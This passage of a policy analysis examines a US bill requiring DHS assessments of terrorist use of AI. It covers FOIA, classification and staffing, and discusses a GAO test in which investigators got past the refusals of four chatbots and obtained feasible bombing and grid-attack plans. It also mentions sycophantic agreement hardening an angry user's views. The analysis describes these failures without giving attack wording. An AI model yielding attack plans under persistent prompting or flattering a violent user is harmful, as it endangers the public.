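AI might also affect a person's intentions. A chatbot that repeatedly agreed with an angry user could harden his views and make an attack more likely without teaching him anything. The bill's recruitment purpose doesn't clearly cover this, because it concerns people who use AI to spread extremist messages or to radicalize others.

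Using a chatbot can also help police catch an attacker. It can leave a record with the company, on the attacker's device or both, and the company may notice the plan before anyone gets hurt. Search histories can help police too, but a long conversation may reveal much more about a person's intentions than a few search terms. To judge whether AI has helped terrorists overall, DHS would also need to count plots that failed because of such records.

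### GAO's test of four chatbots

GAO investigated what an attacker could get from a chatbot. It began the work in December 2025 at Senator Hassan's request, three months before Pfluger asked for his own review. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios: an attack with explosives intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned each of the four most-used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to a scenario.

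The tests took place in spring 2026 without the companies' knowledge. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) notes that this was unusual work for GAO, which mostly reviews government programs. Every platform refused at first, but the investigators overcame the safeguards. Each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved explosives and two targeted the grid. GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

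GAO judged all four plans feasible. Its investigators checked them through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. According to FedScoop, the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect. Nobody carried out the plans, and GAO worked with experts to decide which parts it could check safely. The finding is therefore an expert judgment, which is weaker evidence than a successful trial but much stronger than a chatbot's assurance that the plan would work.

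The plans also contained errors. According to Mascaro, one had roads in the wrong places, and for another, investigators found high walls that would make it difficult to see the targets. An attacker who didn't check the chatbot's plan might fail. Visiting the site could probably help the attacker correct such mistakes, but it would take time and might attract attention.

GAO acknowledged that the information in the plans was not new, but was concerned that the platforms had assembled it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That speed could plausibly help an attacker, because a person who must read dozens of documents, decide which are reliable and fit them together may give up, make a mistake or mention the plan to someone who reports it. But GAO did not measure how long the work would take without AI, so its test is better evidence that the platforms took hours than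 that the same work would otherwise take weeks or months.

GAO also cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators are professional researchers who could work on the problem during office hours. A terrorist with less patience or skill might take longer or never finish, although one who already knew something about explosives might need less help than GAO did.

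### What the companies said

All four companies said they had improved their models or safeguards since the tests. They also raised several objections. The best was that GAO had no comparison group, so it had not shown whether a search engine would have produced the same material (Raw Story, *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail*, 2026). Uplift trials include such a group.

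GAO could fix this with a fairly small trial, because the effect it describes is so large. Suppose it gave five teams a chatbot and the internet, gave five similar teams only the internet, and had experts grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. There are 252 ways to choose five teams out of ten, so if AI made no difference, the chance that the five AI teams would be the five fastest would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. Ten teams could provide good evidence of a difference between hours and weeks, while the laboratory trials of virus work would need hundreds of people to detect a much smaller effect.

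Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings, Mascaro reported. GAO had redacted much of the evidence from its report to prevent misuse, but shared its findings with companies that asked for them, according to ABC News. Anthropic also said it expects any single protection to fail and so uses several layers. Layering safeguards is sensible, but in this test the combined layers on each platform did not stop the investigators from getting a plan.

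Anthropic also disputed GAO's comparison of the models. GAO tested each platform only once, on one of the two scenarios, so its results can't show which company has the best safeguards. They are more informative about the four platforms as a group, but still imprecise. With four successes in four independent tests, the true success rate could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. Even that rate would be worrying, since an attacker who failed once could try again.

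Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Almost any published test of AI is out of date in this way, and the yearly assessments would be more so, because they could describe events almost two years old. The best response is to repeat the test on new models, which would also show whether the promised improvements had worked.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that GAO had used a paid American account, saying it considers such accounts less risky and moderates them differently. The objection has some merit, because payment details can help police identify a user. But many terrorists could pay for a subscription, and a suicide bomber may not care about being identified afterwards.

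OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. In late October it had announced tighter limits on what ChatGPT says about weapons and past mass attacks. Rijo reports that teenagers will no longer get practical details about weapons, even when they show no sign of violent intent. Constantin reports that some of the new limits also apply to adults. The rules for teenagers could help prevent school shootings but would not have stopped GAO's investigators or most of the terrorists the bill covers.

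One company gave GAO a breakdown of more than 300 prompts the investigators had submitted. About a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said in a GAO video interview that this breakdown almost showed off the safeguards, but that they had not worked in this case because the investigators still got the information they wanted.

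A high refusal rate can be misleading when someone keeps trying. If a chatbot refused 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt were independent, a person who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, however, and one answer is not a complete plan. Repeated refusals are also useful to anyone monitoring the account, because the company could close it after the first few. In GAO's test, one platform locked the account only after providing the information, Raw Story reported. Another erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake.

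### What tests and incident counts can each reveal

A test like GAO's can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it. DHS could repeat the same scenarios each year with new models and see whether plans took more or less time to obtain. It would know how many attempts it made and how many failed, which it will never know for real terrorists. A test also doesn't depend on police seizing a phone or a company handing over a conversation.

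But GAO's investigators had no intention of attacking anyone, so their results can't show how many terrorists have tried to use a chatbot, how many gave up after a refusal, or how many got a plan and then failed to buy what they needed. Even if every chatbot could produce a feasible plan, attacks might remain rare because very few people want to commit them.

Real incidents can answer some of these questions. In the Palm Springs case, an attacker used AI for research and obtained materials allegedly supplied by a friend, a combination GAO's test did not examine. If DHS found that an accomplice had supplied the materials in eight of ten such cases, it would have good reason to recommend closer monitoring of suppliers. A test of chatbots alone would not reveal that pattern.

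Incident counts also show what terrorists ask chatbots for. GAO chose its scenarios with experts, who may have worried about the wrong things. If attackers mainly used chatbots to translate messages between accomplices, or to look for reasons to go ahead with an attack, safeguards that block bomb recipes would miss most of the misuse.

To make the cases useful, DHS could record what each suspect asked, what the chatbot answered, whether the suspect acted on the answer, and whether the same information was easy to find elsewhere. Noting only that a suspect had used a chatbot would not be enough, because that will soon be true of most suspects in any kind of crime. The public evidence on these points is fairly good for Las Vegas and almost nonexistent for Tumbler Ridge.

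### Whether to widen the required list

Congress could add attacks with ordinary weapons to the two purposes that each assessment must cover. If it added only bombs and missiles, DHS could ignore a terrorist who used a chatbot to plan a shooting. If it added only "planning attacks", DHS could argue that building a missile was weapons development, not planning. A phrase such as "planning, preparing for or carrying out an attack by any means" would avoid both problems. The table applies three versions of the list of purposes to the known cases, ignoring their dates and assuming that "foreign" does not apply to individuals.

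| Case | Bill as written | Bombs and missiles added | All attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion | Optional at most | Required only if DHS considers it terrorism | Required only if DHS considers it terrorism |
| Palm Springs bombing | Optional | Required | Required |
| Florida State shooting | Optional at most | Optional at most | Required only if DHS considers it terrorism |
| Missile attempts in Yemen | Optional | Required if the users were terrorists | Required if the users were terrorists |

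Terrorists overwhelmingly use ordinary weapons, which is the strongest reason to widen the list. An assessment that left these weapons out could report no weapons cases in a year when several bombers had consulted chatbots, and many readers would find that reassuring. It would also disappoint the bill's supporters, since Scott's office and speakers in the House described a report that would cover planned attacks. A briefing that lawmakers attended on the misuse of AI tools dealt largely with bombings and mass shootings, according to the article on the House Homeland Security Committee's website.

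The FBI already investigates attacks with ordinary weapons and would have to tell DHS what it learned about AI, so DHS would mainly have to analyze files that other agencies had compiled.

The main argument for a narrow list is that DHS would have very little money for the work. If there were 30 cases a year and each took an analyst three days, the work would take 90 working days, or about 40% of one person's year. CBO's estimate for the whole bill is too small to pay for even one experienced analyst. The extra work could crowd out the CBRN section, which is harder to write and has fewer obvious cases. Ordinary attacks also get plenty of press coverage and criminal investigation already, while a careful assessment of biological risks is less likely to appear without the report.

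Civil liberties are another concern. People ask chatbots about guns, explosives and past attacks for innocent reasons, including fiction, hunting and homework. If DHS had to analyze every attempt to plan an attack with AI, it might use that requirement to justify pressing companies and police for more of these conversations. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the new category to cases where prosecutors have filed terrorism charges or the attacker has died. That would leave out some early plots, but it would also keep the workload manageable.

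On balance, the wider list with that limit seems better. It would add the cases Congress is most likely to ask about, and most would need only a page each. DHS could protect the CBRN section by writing it first and setting aside staff for it.

Holding up the House bill, H.R. 1736, for this change in December would still be a mistake, because any amendment would send it back to the House. The Senate could pass the bill as it stands, and the committees could then ask DHS in writing to include attacks with ordinary weapons. DHS would probably agree. If both bills expire in January, Pfluger and Scott could put the broader wording in the next version.

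Hassan wants a separate law that would require AI companies to report illegal activity to the police, according to Raw Story. DHS could then learn of many more attempted plots than it would now, especially those in which the AI refused to help.

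## What the public would be allowed to read

Before releasing information about an incident to the public, DHS would have to remove classified facts, facts labeled "For Official Use Only", and anything protected by the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions.

The Senate draft applies the last two filters to the whole unclassified portion of the assessment, not only to the copy on the DHS website. Read literally, this would stop DHS from including protected facts in the unclassified text it sends to Congress. DHS could move them to the annex, which can hold unclassified paragraphs alongside secret ones, but congressional aides without a security clearance could not read them there. In practice, DHS might send the committees a full unclassified text and post a shorter one, but the public would see the same version either way.

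The draft sets no deadline for posting the assessments publicly. DHS took about two months to release its 2024 report on AI and CBRN weapons, and it could legally take longer to release these.

### The classified annex

Officials can classify information if they reasonably expect its release to damage national security. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes three levels: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. Officials would probably classify a foreign government's tip about an ISIS media team, because publishing it could reveal the source.

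An analyst who summarizes a Secret report must normally mark the summary Secret too, and DHS can't declassify another agency's information on its own. The Director of National Intelligence can declassify intelligence after consulting the agency that produced it. The director has only a consultative role in the assessment, but this power could largely determine how much intelligence the public sees.

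Neither bill limits what DHS may put in the annex, and agencies often classify too much. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government, examined nine of the guides that tell officials what to classify and found faults in eight. Some faults were minor, such as a missing signature, but three guides gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much to the reader's judgment. None of the nine came from DHS. The office's director told the president that overclassification erodes public trust and puts national security at risk.

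DHS could keep more out of the annex by looking for a second source. If an intercepted message and a seized laptop both showed that a man had used a chatbot to write propaganda, DHS could describe the laptop and leave out the message.

### The outdated "For Official Use Only" label

DHS long put "For Official Use Only" on sensitive documents that were not classified. DHS's *Handling and Disseminating Sensitive But Unclassified Information*, a guide for companies that run critical infrastructure, listed information that could indicate the government's "intentions, capabilities, operations, or activities" among what the label covered. According to Government Executive (2005), two federal employee unions objected that the category was so broad and vague that it could be used to cover up misconduct.

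A 2010 executive order replaced such labels with a single system for all federal agencies, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) requires agencies to stop using the older labels and voids any that remain on documents. It also forbids officials from using the new label to hide lawbreaking or incompetence, or to avoid embarrassment.

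DHS reported that it had completed its CUI policy by the end of September 2024, but the old label has lasted longer in parts of the department. The Coast Guard, part of DHS, told its staff to switch to CUI on 20 July 2026, according to *Coast Guard adopts ‘CUI’ framework to better protect sensitive information* (Barido, 2026). A Coast Guard report from March 2026, which falls within the period of the first assessment, could therefore carry the old label. State fusion centers may also use it, because the federal rule doesn't apply to them directly.

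Both bills nevertheless refer only to "For Official Use Only". If DHS took the phrase literally, it would keep very little off the website, since federal agencies should no longer be using the label. If DHS instead assumed that Congress meant the replacement label, CUI, it would exclude far more. For example, CUI includes sensitive information from any DHS criminal investigation if its unauthorized release could harm the department's mission, according to the National Archives' *CUI Category* page on homeland security enforcement.

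The literal reading is better. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency must decide whether to release information under FOIA based on its content, whatever its label. So if DHS kept a paragraph off the website only because of a label, anyone could request it, and DHS would need a better reason to refuse. DHS can also remove a CUI label when it decides to publish, so even the broader reading would mainly make withholding easier and would not require much of it. Congress could avoid the question by deleting the phrase from the next version of the bill, because FOIA already protects the facts that need protection.

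### What FOIA could remove

The table lists the exemptions most likely to affect an assessment.

| Exemption | What it protects | What DHS might remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | A foreign government's tip about an ISIS media team |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | Testimony to a grand jury |
| 4 | Confidential business information | An AI company's method for detecting dangerous users |
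| 5 | Internal deliberation | Analysts' arguments over an early draft |
| 6 and 7(C) | Personal privacy | The name of a suspect who has not been charged |
| 7(A) | Pending law enforcement proceedings | Evidence that prosecutors plan to use at trial |
| 7(E) | Law enforcement techniques | How the FBI identified an anonymous account |

Exemption 7 covers information compiled for law enforcement. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that such information keeps its protection when an agency summarizes it for another purpose, so DHS could still apply the exemption to facts from FBI files.

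Agencies use some parts of Exemption 7 far more than others. *Exemption 7*, a set of Department of Justice training slides, counts 486,454 uses of the privacy part in fiscal 2025, 348,702 of the techniques part, and 11,244 of the part on pending proceedings. Those figures cover all kinds of requests. The part on pending proceedings would probably matter more in these assessments, because many of the previous year's suspects would still be awaiting trial.

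The techniques exemption is fairly easy to use. In a 2025 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the government's burden as "a low bar", though an agency must still give the court enough information to assess its claim. But the exemption protects investigators' techniques, so if an ISIS supporter tricked a chatbot into writing propaganda, his method would not qualify unless describing it also revealed how investigators work. To withhold it, DHS might have to rely on another part of Exemption 7, which covers information that could endanger someone's life or safety.

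The exemption for internal deliberation is a weaker reason to withhold anything in a finished assessment. It protects communications within and between agencies, and Congress is not an agency. DHS could keep its drafts private but would struggle to apply the exemption to recommendations it had already sent to six committees.

The exemptions normally allow agencies to withhold information but don't require it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). Scott's draft says that the unclassified portion "shall not contain" information that FOIA would keep from the public, but DHS could still post harmless information even if an exemption covered it. Since 2016, an agency has also needed to foresee harm from a release in order to withhold information, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, so FOIA would not normally keep harmless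 information from the public. A cautious lawyer at DHS might still advise leaving such information out.

### One case in three versions

The following case is invented. It develops the earlier example of an Ohio man who used a chatbot to translate ISIS propaganda.

| Version | How the case might read |
|---|---|
| Classified annex | A partner government reported that an ISIS media official was sending recruitment texts to a man in Columbus, Ohio. In March 2026 the man asked a commercial chatbot to translate 12 of them. It translated nine and refused three. His posts drew about 40,000 views. The official has since contacted two other people in the United States, whom the FBI is investigating. |
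| Version for police | In March 2026 a man in Ohio used a commercial chatbot to translate ISIS recruitment texts into English. Detectives found the originals and nine translations on his laptop. In similar cases, investigators should consider seeking a warrant for the suspect's chatbot records. |
| DHS website | In 2026 a person in the United States used a commercial chatbot to translate ISIS recruitment material and posted the results online. The chatbot refused some of the requests. |

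DHS would have good reasons to remove the foreign tip and the two open investigations, but weaker reasons to leave out the numbers. Knowing that the chatbot refused three of 12 requests would help researchers judge its safeguards without helping anyone evade them. The AI company might object that the figures were confidential business information, but DHS could publish them without naming the company.

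If prosecutors had charged the man, DHS could also cite the public court file. Readers could then check the summary against the evidence, and DHS would reveal only what a reporter could already find. Without a public file, the website version would be nearly impossible to check.

### Whether publication would help terrorists

A public assessment could warn people who would never see a secret one. Parents and teachers might learn what AI-made recruitment material looks like, and a small AI company without its own investigators might learn how terrorists misuse larger companies' models. The warning would often come late, so it would be most useful for methods that change slowly, such as translation.

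Outside experts could also correct mistakes. Claims about terrorism tend to become exaggerated as people repeat them, as happened with the al-Qaeda AI "workshop" before the story reached Congress. A researcher who had read the original announcement could have corrected the claim if DHS had repeated it publicly, but in a classified annex the mistake might go uncorrected for years.

Publication would also put some pressure on agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that releases under FOIA can alert Congress to facts and help it oversee agencies. If the public assessment listed contributions by agency, an FBI office that had sent DHS nothing all year might have to explain why. But officials who expect criticism may write vaguely or move awkward findings to the annex. The committees could guard against this by comparing the two versions and asking about each omission.

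The most serious objection is that DHS might teach terrorists what works. If it published the exact wording that got a chatbot to help with a weapon, others could copy it. But DHS can tell the public what someone attempted and whether it worked without printing the instructions. GAO took roughly this approach when it published its test of four chatbots with much of the evidence redacted. For biological weapons, even a general description of a successful method could be risky, so DHS should leave more out.

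Critics could also argue that an official report would give terrorist groups publicity. There is some evidence for this, since at least one ISIS supporter has cited Western fears as a reason to adopt AI. Still, terrorist propaganda already gets plenty of press coverage, so a dry government report would probably add little. DHS could reduce the risk by leaving out images, links and the names of propagandists who want attention.

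Even an annual total can reveal something about sources. Suppose a terrorist cell asked a chatbot about nerve agents in 2026. If DHS reported no CBRN incidents for that year, the cell might conclude that nobody had noticed, and if DHS reported one, the cell might suspect that investigators had found it. DHS could publish a range for small totals, such as "fewer than five", which would tell the public less but make such guesses much harder.

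The government already publishes totals about secret work without exposing the cases behind them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence releases yearly figures on the use of surveillance powers and explains how the government oversees those powers. It released the 2025 figures on 1 April 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*. DHS's figures would be less reliable and slower to compile, because agencies know how often they use their own powers, whereas DHS would have to find out what terrorists did.

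On balance, DHS should publish most of what it finds about propaganda, because terrorists have usually made that material public themselves. It has better reasons to keep its findings about weapons secret, though it could still publish a range for the number of attempts and describe how far they got.

### Privacy and civil liberties

Scott's draft requires the secretary to coordinate each assessment so that it complies with "applicable law and protections" on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. DHS would have to obey those laws anyway, so the clause adds little beyond making the secretary responsible for checking. Pfluger's February 2025 draft was stronger because it required three named DHS offices to check each assessment before release.

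The duty covers the annex as well as the public text, which is useful because outsiders can't check whether an annex names innocent people. For example, a student who shared an AI-made ISIS video to criticize it should not appear as a suspected recruiter in a secret document he can never read or correct. DHS could also publish a short statement on which office reviewed the assessment and whether that office required changes.

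The clause does not cover information sharing with fusion centers. General privacy law would still apply, but the bill adds no check on what DHS sends to police. That is a significant gap, because being named in a police file may harm a person more than being described anonymously on a website. The FOIA privacy exemptions wouldn't help, because they limit only what agencies release to the public.

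### Recommendations and briefings

Each assessment must include recommendations. DHS could use them to ask Congress for a new law, suggest that AI companies share more information or propose changes to its own work. The bill doesn't require DHS to estimate costs, set priorities or say who should act. It also lets DHS put recommendations in the annex, although a proposal meant for companies or state police to follow would be of little use there.

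DHS would never have to report that it had acted on a recommendation. The bill's opening statement says DHS "must take steps" to address the threat, but this expresses the opinion of Congress and creates no enforceable duty. DHS could recommend better training for fusion centers in 2027, do nothing, and repeat the recommendation in each of the next five assessments.

Congress has a stricter rule for GAO's recommendations. The head of a federal agency that receives one must tell Congress in writing within 180 days what the agency has done about it. A similar rule for these assessments would be a small burden. It would not force DHS to follow its own advice, but it would require DHS to explain why it hadn't.

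Without such a rule, the briefings would be the committees' best regular chance to question the secretary. If DHS delivered the first assessment on 20 December 2027, the secretary would have to brief the committees by 19 January 2028. Members could ask about the annex, press for detail on a vague finding and, from the second year, go through the previous recommendations. But the bill doesn't require a public record of the answers. The committees could ask DHS for a written update on each recommendation before the briefing and publish the unclassified parts themselves.

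## Whether the reports would appear and be any good

Earlier terrorism reports are the best guide to whether DHS would deliver the bill's six assessments on time. Three series are close enough to compare: the domestic terrorism reports that Congress ordered in 2019, DHS's Homeland Threat Assessment, and the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment. Only the intelligence agencies seem to have published theirs in 2026.

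Much of the evidence about DHS comes from *Failure to Protect*, a report that the Democratic minority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee released in July 2026. The report is partisan and came out a few months before the midterm elections. Its factual claims deserve more trust than its judgments about the administration's motives, because they mostly rest on official briefings, budget documents and news reports.

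### The domestic terrorism reports

Section 5602 of the defense act for fiscal 2020 required the FBI and DHS to produce five annual reports on domestic terrorism. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, wrote the provision, which had bipartisan support, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Report Finds Trump Administration Has Dismantled Critical Counterterrorism Infrastructure*. The two agencies had to define domestic terrorism, give statistics on the threat and on their investigations and prosecutions, and explain how they divided their resources. These requirements were more demanding than those in Scott's bill, which asks for an analysis of incidents but no statistics.

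The reports were meant to be yearly, but the agencies published them in May 2021, October 2022 and June 2023, with gaps of 17 months and eight months. According to *Failure to Protect*, each was slightly clearer about the threats than the one before, but all three fell short of what the law required. The Biden administration never released the 2024 report, and the Trump administration had released none by July 2026. The criticism of Biden is more credible because it comes from Democrats, and it suggests that the problem is not confined to one party.

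DHS and the FBI delivered three of the five reports. If each of the six AI assessments had the same chance of appearing, DHS would publish three or four of them, and the chance of getting all six would be only about 5%. This estimate is rough because five reports is a small sample and the chances in different years are not independent. The missing reports were the last two, which suggests that officials gradually stopped performing the duty rather than that the gaps were due to chance. If DHS treated the AI assessments the same way, Congress would not get the later ones, which it would need to see any trend.

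Congress has since extended the reporting duty for another five years, in the DHS spending law for fiscal 2026. The extension shows that lawmakers still want the reports, but it doesn't ensure that the missing ones will appear.

The AI assessments might do better for two reasons. Scott's bill gives the job to one official, the secretary of homeland security, so DHS and the FBI could not each wait for the other. The bill's main subject, foreign terrorist groups, also causes less argument in Washington than domestic extremism. But if DHS decided that the bill covers Americans with no foreign ties, some of the same arguments would return.

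### The Homeland Threat Assessment

DHS began preparing the Homeland Threat Assessment in 2020 as a yearly overview of dangers to the country. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis released the latest public edition on 2 October 2024. That edition warned that the threat of violence from extremists based in the United States would remain high, and that people acting alone or in small groups posed the greatest danger.

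In March 2026, during the war with Iran and after several attacks in the United States, The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026) reported on the missing edition. Tom Warrick, a former DHS counterterrorism official, called the department's silence baffling. DHS replied that federal law enforcement was coordinating directly with local officials and giving them critical intelligence. If so, the police may have had what they needed, but the public still had no assessment.

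DHS did draft a 2026 edition. In *Leaked Doc*, Ken Klippenstein described a copy leaked to him in January. In the draft, DHS called domestic violent extremists the most active plotters. It also said the threat from people in the United States inspired by foreign terrorist groups was at its highest level in five years, and blamed the Israel-Hamas conflict and a resurgence of English-language terrorist media.

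Klippenstein's account doesn't mention AI, although the draft itself may. An AI assessment could still add to the finding about English-language media. ISIS supporters have discussed using AI to translate propaganda, so DHS could investigate whether AI translation explains part of the resurgence or the groups have more English speakers working for them.

The draft also carried the outdated label "For Official Use Only", so the bills' reference to that label could matter more than it should.

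No new Homeland Threat Assessment or domestic terrorism report appears to have come out since July 2026. Before the anniversary of the 11 September attacks, federal authorities issued a bulletin warning that foreign terrorist organizations continued to encourage attacks in the United States and had released propaganda before previous anniversaries (ABC30, *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary warns foreign terrorist groups continue*, 2026). Such a bulletin can help police prepare for a particular date, but it does not replace a review of a year's evidence.

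Publishing such reviews is not unusually difficult. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 official reports by counterterrorism and intelligence services in 23 European Union countries, most of them published in 2025. All of those services are much smaller than DHS.

### The Annual Threat Assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has a better recent record. A 2021 intelligence law requires it to publish a threat assessment every year, and it released its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) on 18 March, using information available up to 14 March. DHS would need longer than four days to collect and check police cases, but the bill's timetable looks slow by comparison.

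The intelligence agencies gave AI more space in their 2026 report than in those of the previous two years, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They called AI a defining technology for the century, described its use in recent wars to influence targeting, and named China as the most capable competitor. The agencies' report covers terrorism and AI in separate chapters.

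Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on the day of its release. Her prepared remarks, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), describe Islamist groups turning to propaganda after losing much of their ability to carry out large attacks. She did not mention AI in that passage. Her example of criminals using AI was a data-extortion operation against governments, hospitals and other targets.

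Congress heard more about terrorists and AI at the equivalent hearing in 2024. William Burns, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said that threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had made AI videos to inspire attacks by individuals, according to Defense One. He gave no figures. An annual report on terrorist use of AI would give the agencies a regular place to say where and why terrorists were using it, and whether that use had grown.

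Gabbard's remarks also gave numbers that DHS could build on. She counted at least three Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States in 2025 and at least 15 plotters whom the authorities stopped. About half of the plotters had some online contact with Islamist terrorists. If DHS could add that, for example, four of the 15 had used a chatbot to prepare, Congress would learn more than from a large count of AI-made posts.

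According to Fox News, the agencies judged in the same assessment that lone attackers inspired by extremist ideologies were the most likely terrorist threat to the country. This strengthens the case for reading the bill to cover all individuals, because an AI assessment limited to organizations could miss such attackers.

The intelligence agencies published their 2026 edition on time, but in *Failure to Protect*, Senate Democrats objected that it omitted domestic terrorism and a warning, included in the 2024 and 2025 editions, about Iran's networks inside the United States. Readers can compare editions fairly easily when a report comes out every year, which is another reason missing editions matter.

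### Who is left to write it

The table lists losses that Democrats on the Senate and House homeland security committees reported between July and September 2026.

| Body | Its likely part in the assessment | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis | Writing it | About 300 staff |
| DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office | Advising on CBRN weapons | DHS dissolved it |
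| ODNI | Advising DHS and supplying intelligence | More than half its staff since January 2025 |
| FBI | Supplying case files | More than 2,600 staff since fiscal 2024 |
| University of Maryland terrorism database | Listing attacks and plots | DHS cancelled its contract |

The intelligence office gave the figure of 300 in a briefing to Senate staff in May. In September Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote that the office had lost nearly half its workforce (House Homeland Security Democrats (2026)). Together the two claims would imply an original staff of a little over 600, but they may cover different periods. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 appears to cut more positions, although the office's leaders had earlier said they would rebuild.

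The office could still produce a yearly report after losing 300 people, since CBO assumed in its cost estimate that the work would take less than one analyst's time. A larger staff doesn't guarantee that reports come out on time, as the 2024 domestic terrorism report didn't appear under Biden, before these cuts. The cuts seem more likely to affect quality. A small team could summarize press reports and company publications, but it would struggle to chase missing case files, question a doubtful claim from another agency or recheck last year's count.

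The CBRN section would probably suffer most. The dissolved weapons office wrote DHS's 2024 report on AI and CBRN risks. The FBI has also folded its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate into its Counterterrorism Division, according to news reports and an April 2026 organization chart that Senate Democrats cite. Some of the experts may be doing similar work under another name. But DHS would have to find them, and a general terrorism analyst would find it hard to learn enough biology in the weeks before a deadline.

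After losing its contract, the University of Maryland kept its database of terrorism and targeted violence going with other money, but had to leave out attackers' motives. Without that information, DHS can't tell from the database which attacks meet the bills' definition of terrorism. It would have to research every case itself or, probably more cheaply, pay the university to restore the motives.

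The administration does not appear to have replied publicly to *Failure to Protect*. It has answered similar criticism by pointing to results. Allam reported that when ProPublica asked about objections to the administration's May 2026 counterterrorism strategy, the White House spokesperson Olivia Wales said Trump was "crushing terrorist threats to the United States". Gabbard credited military operations in Iraq, Somalia, Yemen and Syria with weakening al-Qaeda and ISIS, and border enforcement with keeping suspected terrorists out. These may be real achievements, but they don't show that DHS has enough analysts to study how terrorists use AI.

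House Republicans blame Democrats for some of the strain. In April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee's *The Democrat Agenda* (2026) accused Senate Democrats of refusing to fund DHS during a shutdown that had already lasted more than 70 days. It said DHS employees had been furloughed or had worked without guaranteed pay for 57% of the fiscal year. Whoever was at fault, another long shutdown in the autumn of 2027 would fall in the last months before the first assessment is due.

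### Political influence

An administration can also spoil an assessment by deciding in advance what it should find. DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis would probably write the one this bill requires. In 2020 a whistleblower alleged that DHS leaders had told the office to play down white supremacist violence and emphasize the threat from Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, to match Trump's rhetoric.

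*Failure to Protect* gives more recent examples. In 2025 Gabbard fired the heads of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, after a leaked analysis contradicted the administration on links between Venezuela's government and the gang Tren de Aragua. A later CIA survey found a significant increase in employees who worried that political influence was undermining objective analysis. The administration also wants to place the DHS intelligence office directly under the secretary, which Senate Democrats fear would make its work more political.

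The concern extends beyond Congress. The Washington Institute's *The Looming Terrorist Threats to America* lists "ideological distortion" among the problems facing counterterrorism officials. Ware's *At a Mosque in San Diego, Trump’s Counterterrorism Strategy Falls Flat* (2026) criticizes the May strategy for putting political rhetoric ahead of an accurate account of the threat.

The administration makes the same accusation against its predecessor. It presents the strategy as a response to Biden's misuse of counterterrorism powers, and Republican leaders have often described his focus on the violent far right as an attack on conservatives. The risk to the assessments exists whichever side is right. If the president signed the bill this month, the first two assessments would be due under Trump and the other four under the next president, so both parties have some reason to want safeguards.

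DHS could mislead most easily in a report on AI by choosing cases selectively. It could describe ten left-wing users of AI in detail and mention no white supremacists, and every sentence might still be true. The administration also influences which groups the reports must cover. It has designated four foreign left-wing groups as terrorist organizations, so DHS would have to analyze any relevant use of AI by them, although Senate Democrats see no evidence that they threaten Americans.

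Outside lists offer a partial check on DHS's choice of cases. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 74 plots and attacks in the United States in 2025 and attributed 16 of them to nihilism, a rejection of society that often comes with a wish to speed its collapse. That was more than twice the number it attributed to militant Islamism. It could not identify an ideology in 32 cases. If DHS's cases came almost entirely from one ideology, Congress could ask why. Supporters of one cause may use AI more than others, but DHS should be able to show evidence of that.

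### If DHS misses a deadline

Neither bill sets a penalty or any other automatic consequence for a late or missing assessment. DHS would not even have to brief the committees, because the 30-day deadline for the briefing starts only when DHS submits the assessment. This is a serious flaw in the bill, since Congress would most need to question the secretary when no report had arrived.

The committees would probably begin with phone calls and letters, though recent experience is discouraging. In an April letter, House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) complained that DHS had ignored repeated requests for information about its terrorism prevention office. They also said that FBI director Kash Patel had failed to attend the House committee's yearly threats hearing in December 2025, and that their request for a hearing on the prevention office had gone unanswered. According to Bloomberg Government's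 *Top Democrats Cite Iran in Push for Homeland Terrorism Hearing* (2026), they sent a copy of the letter to Pfluger, who chairs the counterterrorism subcommittee.

The minority party can request a hearing, but the chair normally decides whether to hold one, so the secretary would face more pressure if the president's opponents led a committee. A sponsor with a chair's powers could also press a president of the same party. Pfluger would have an obvious reason to ask what had happened to a report he had spent two years trying to create.

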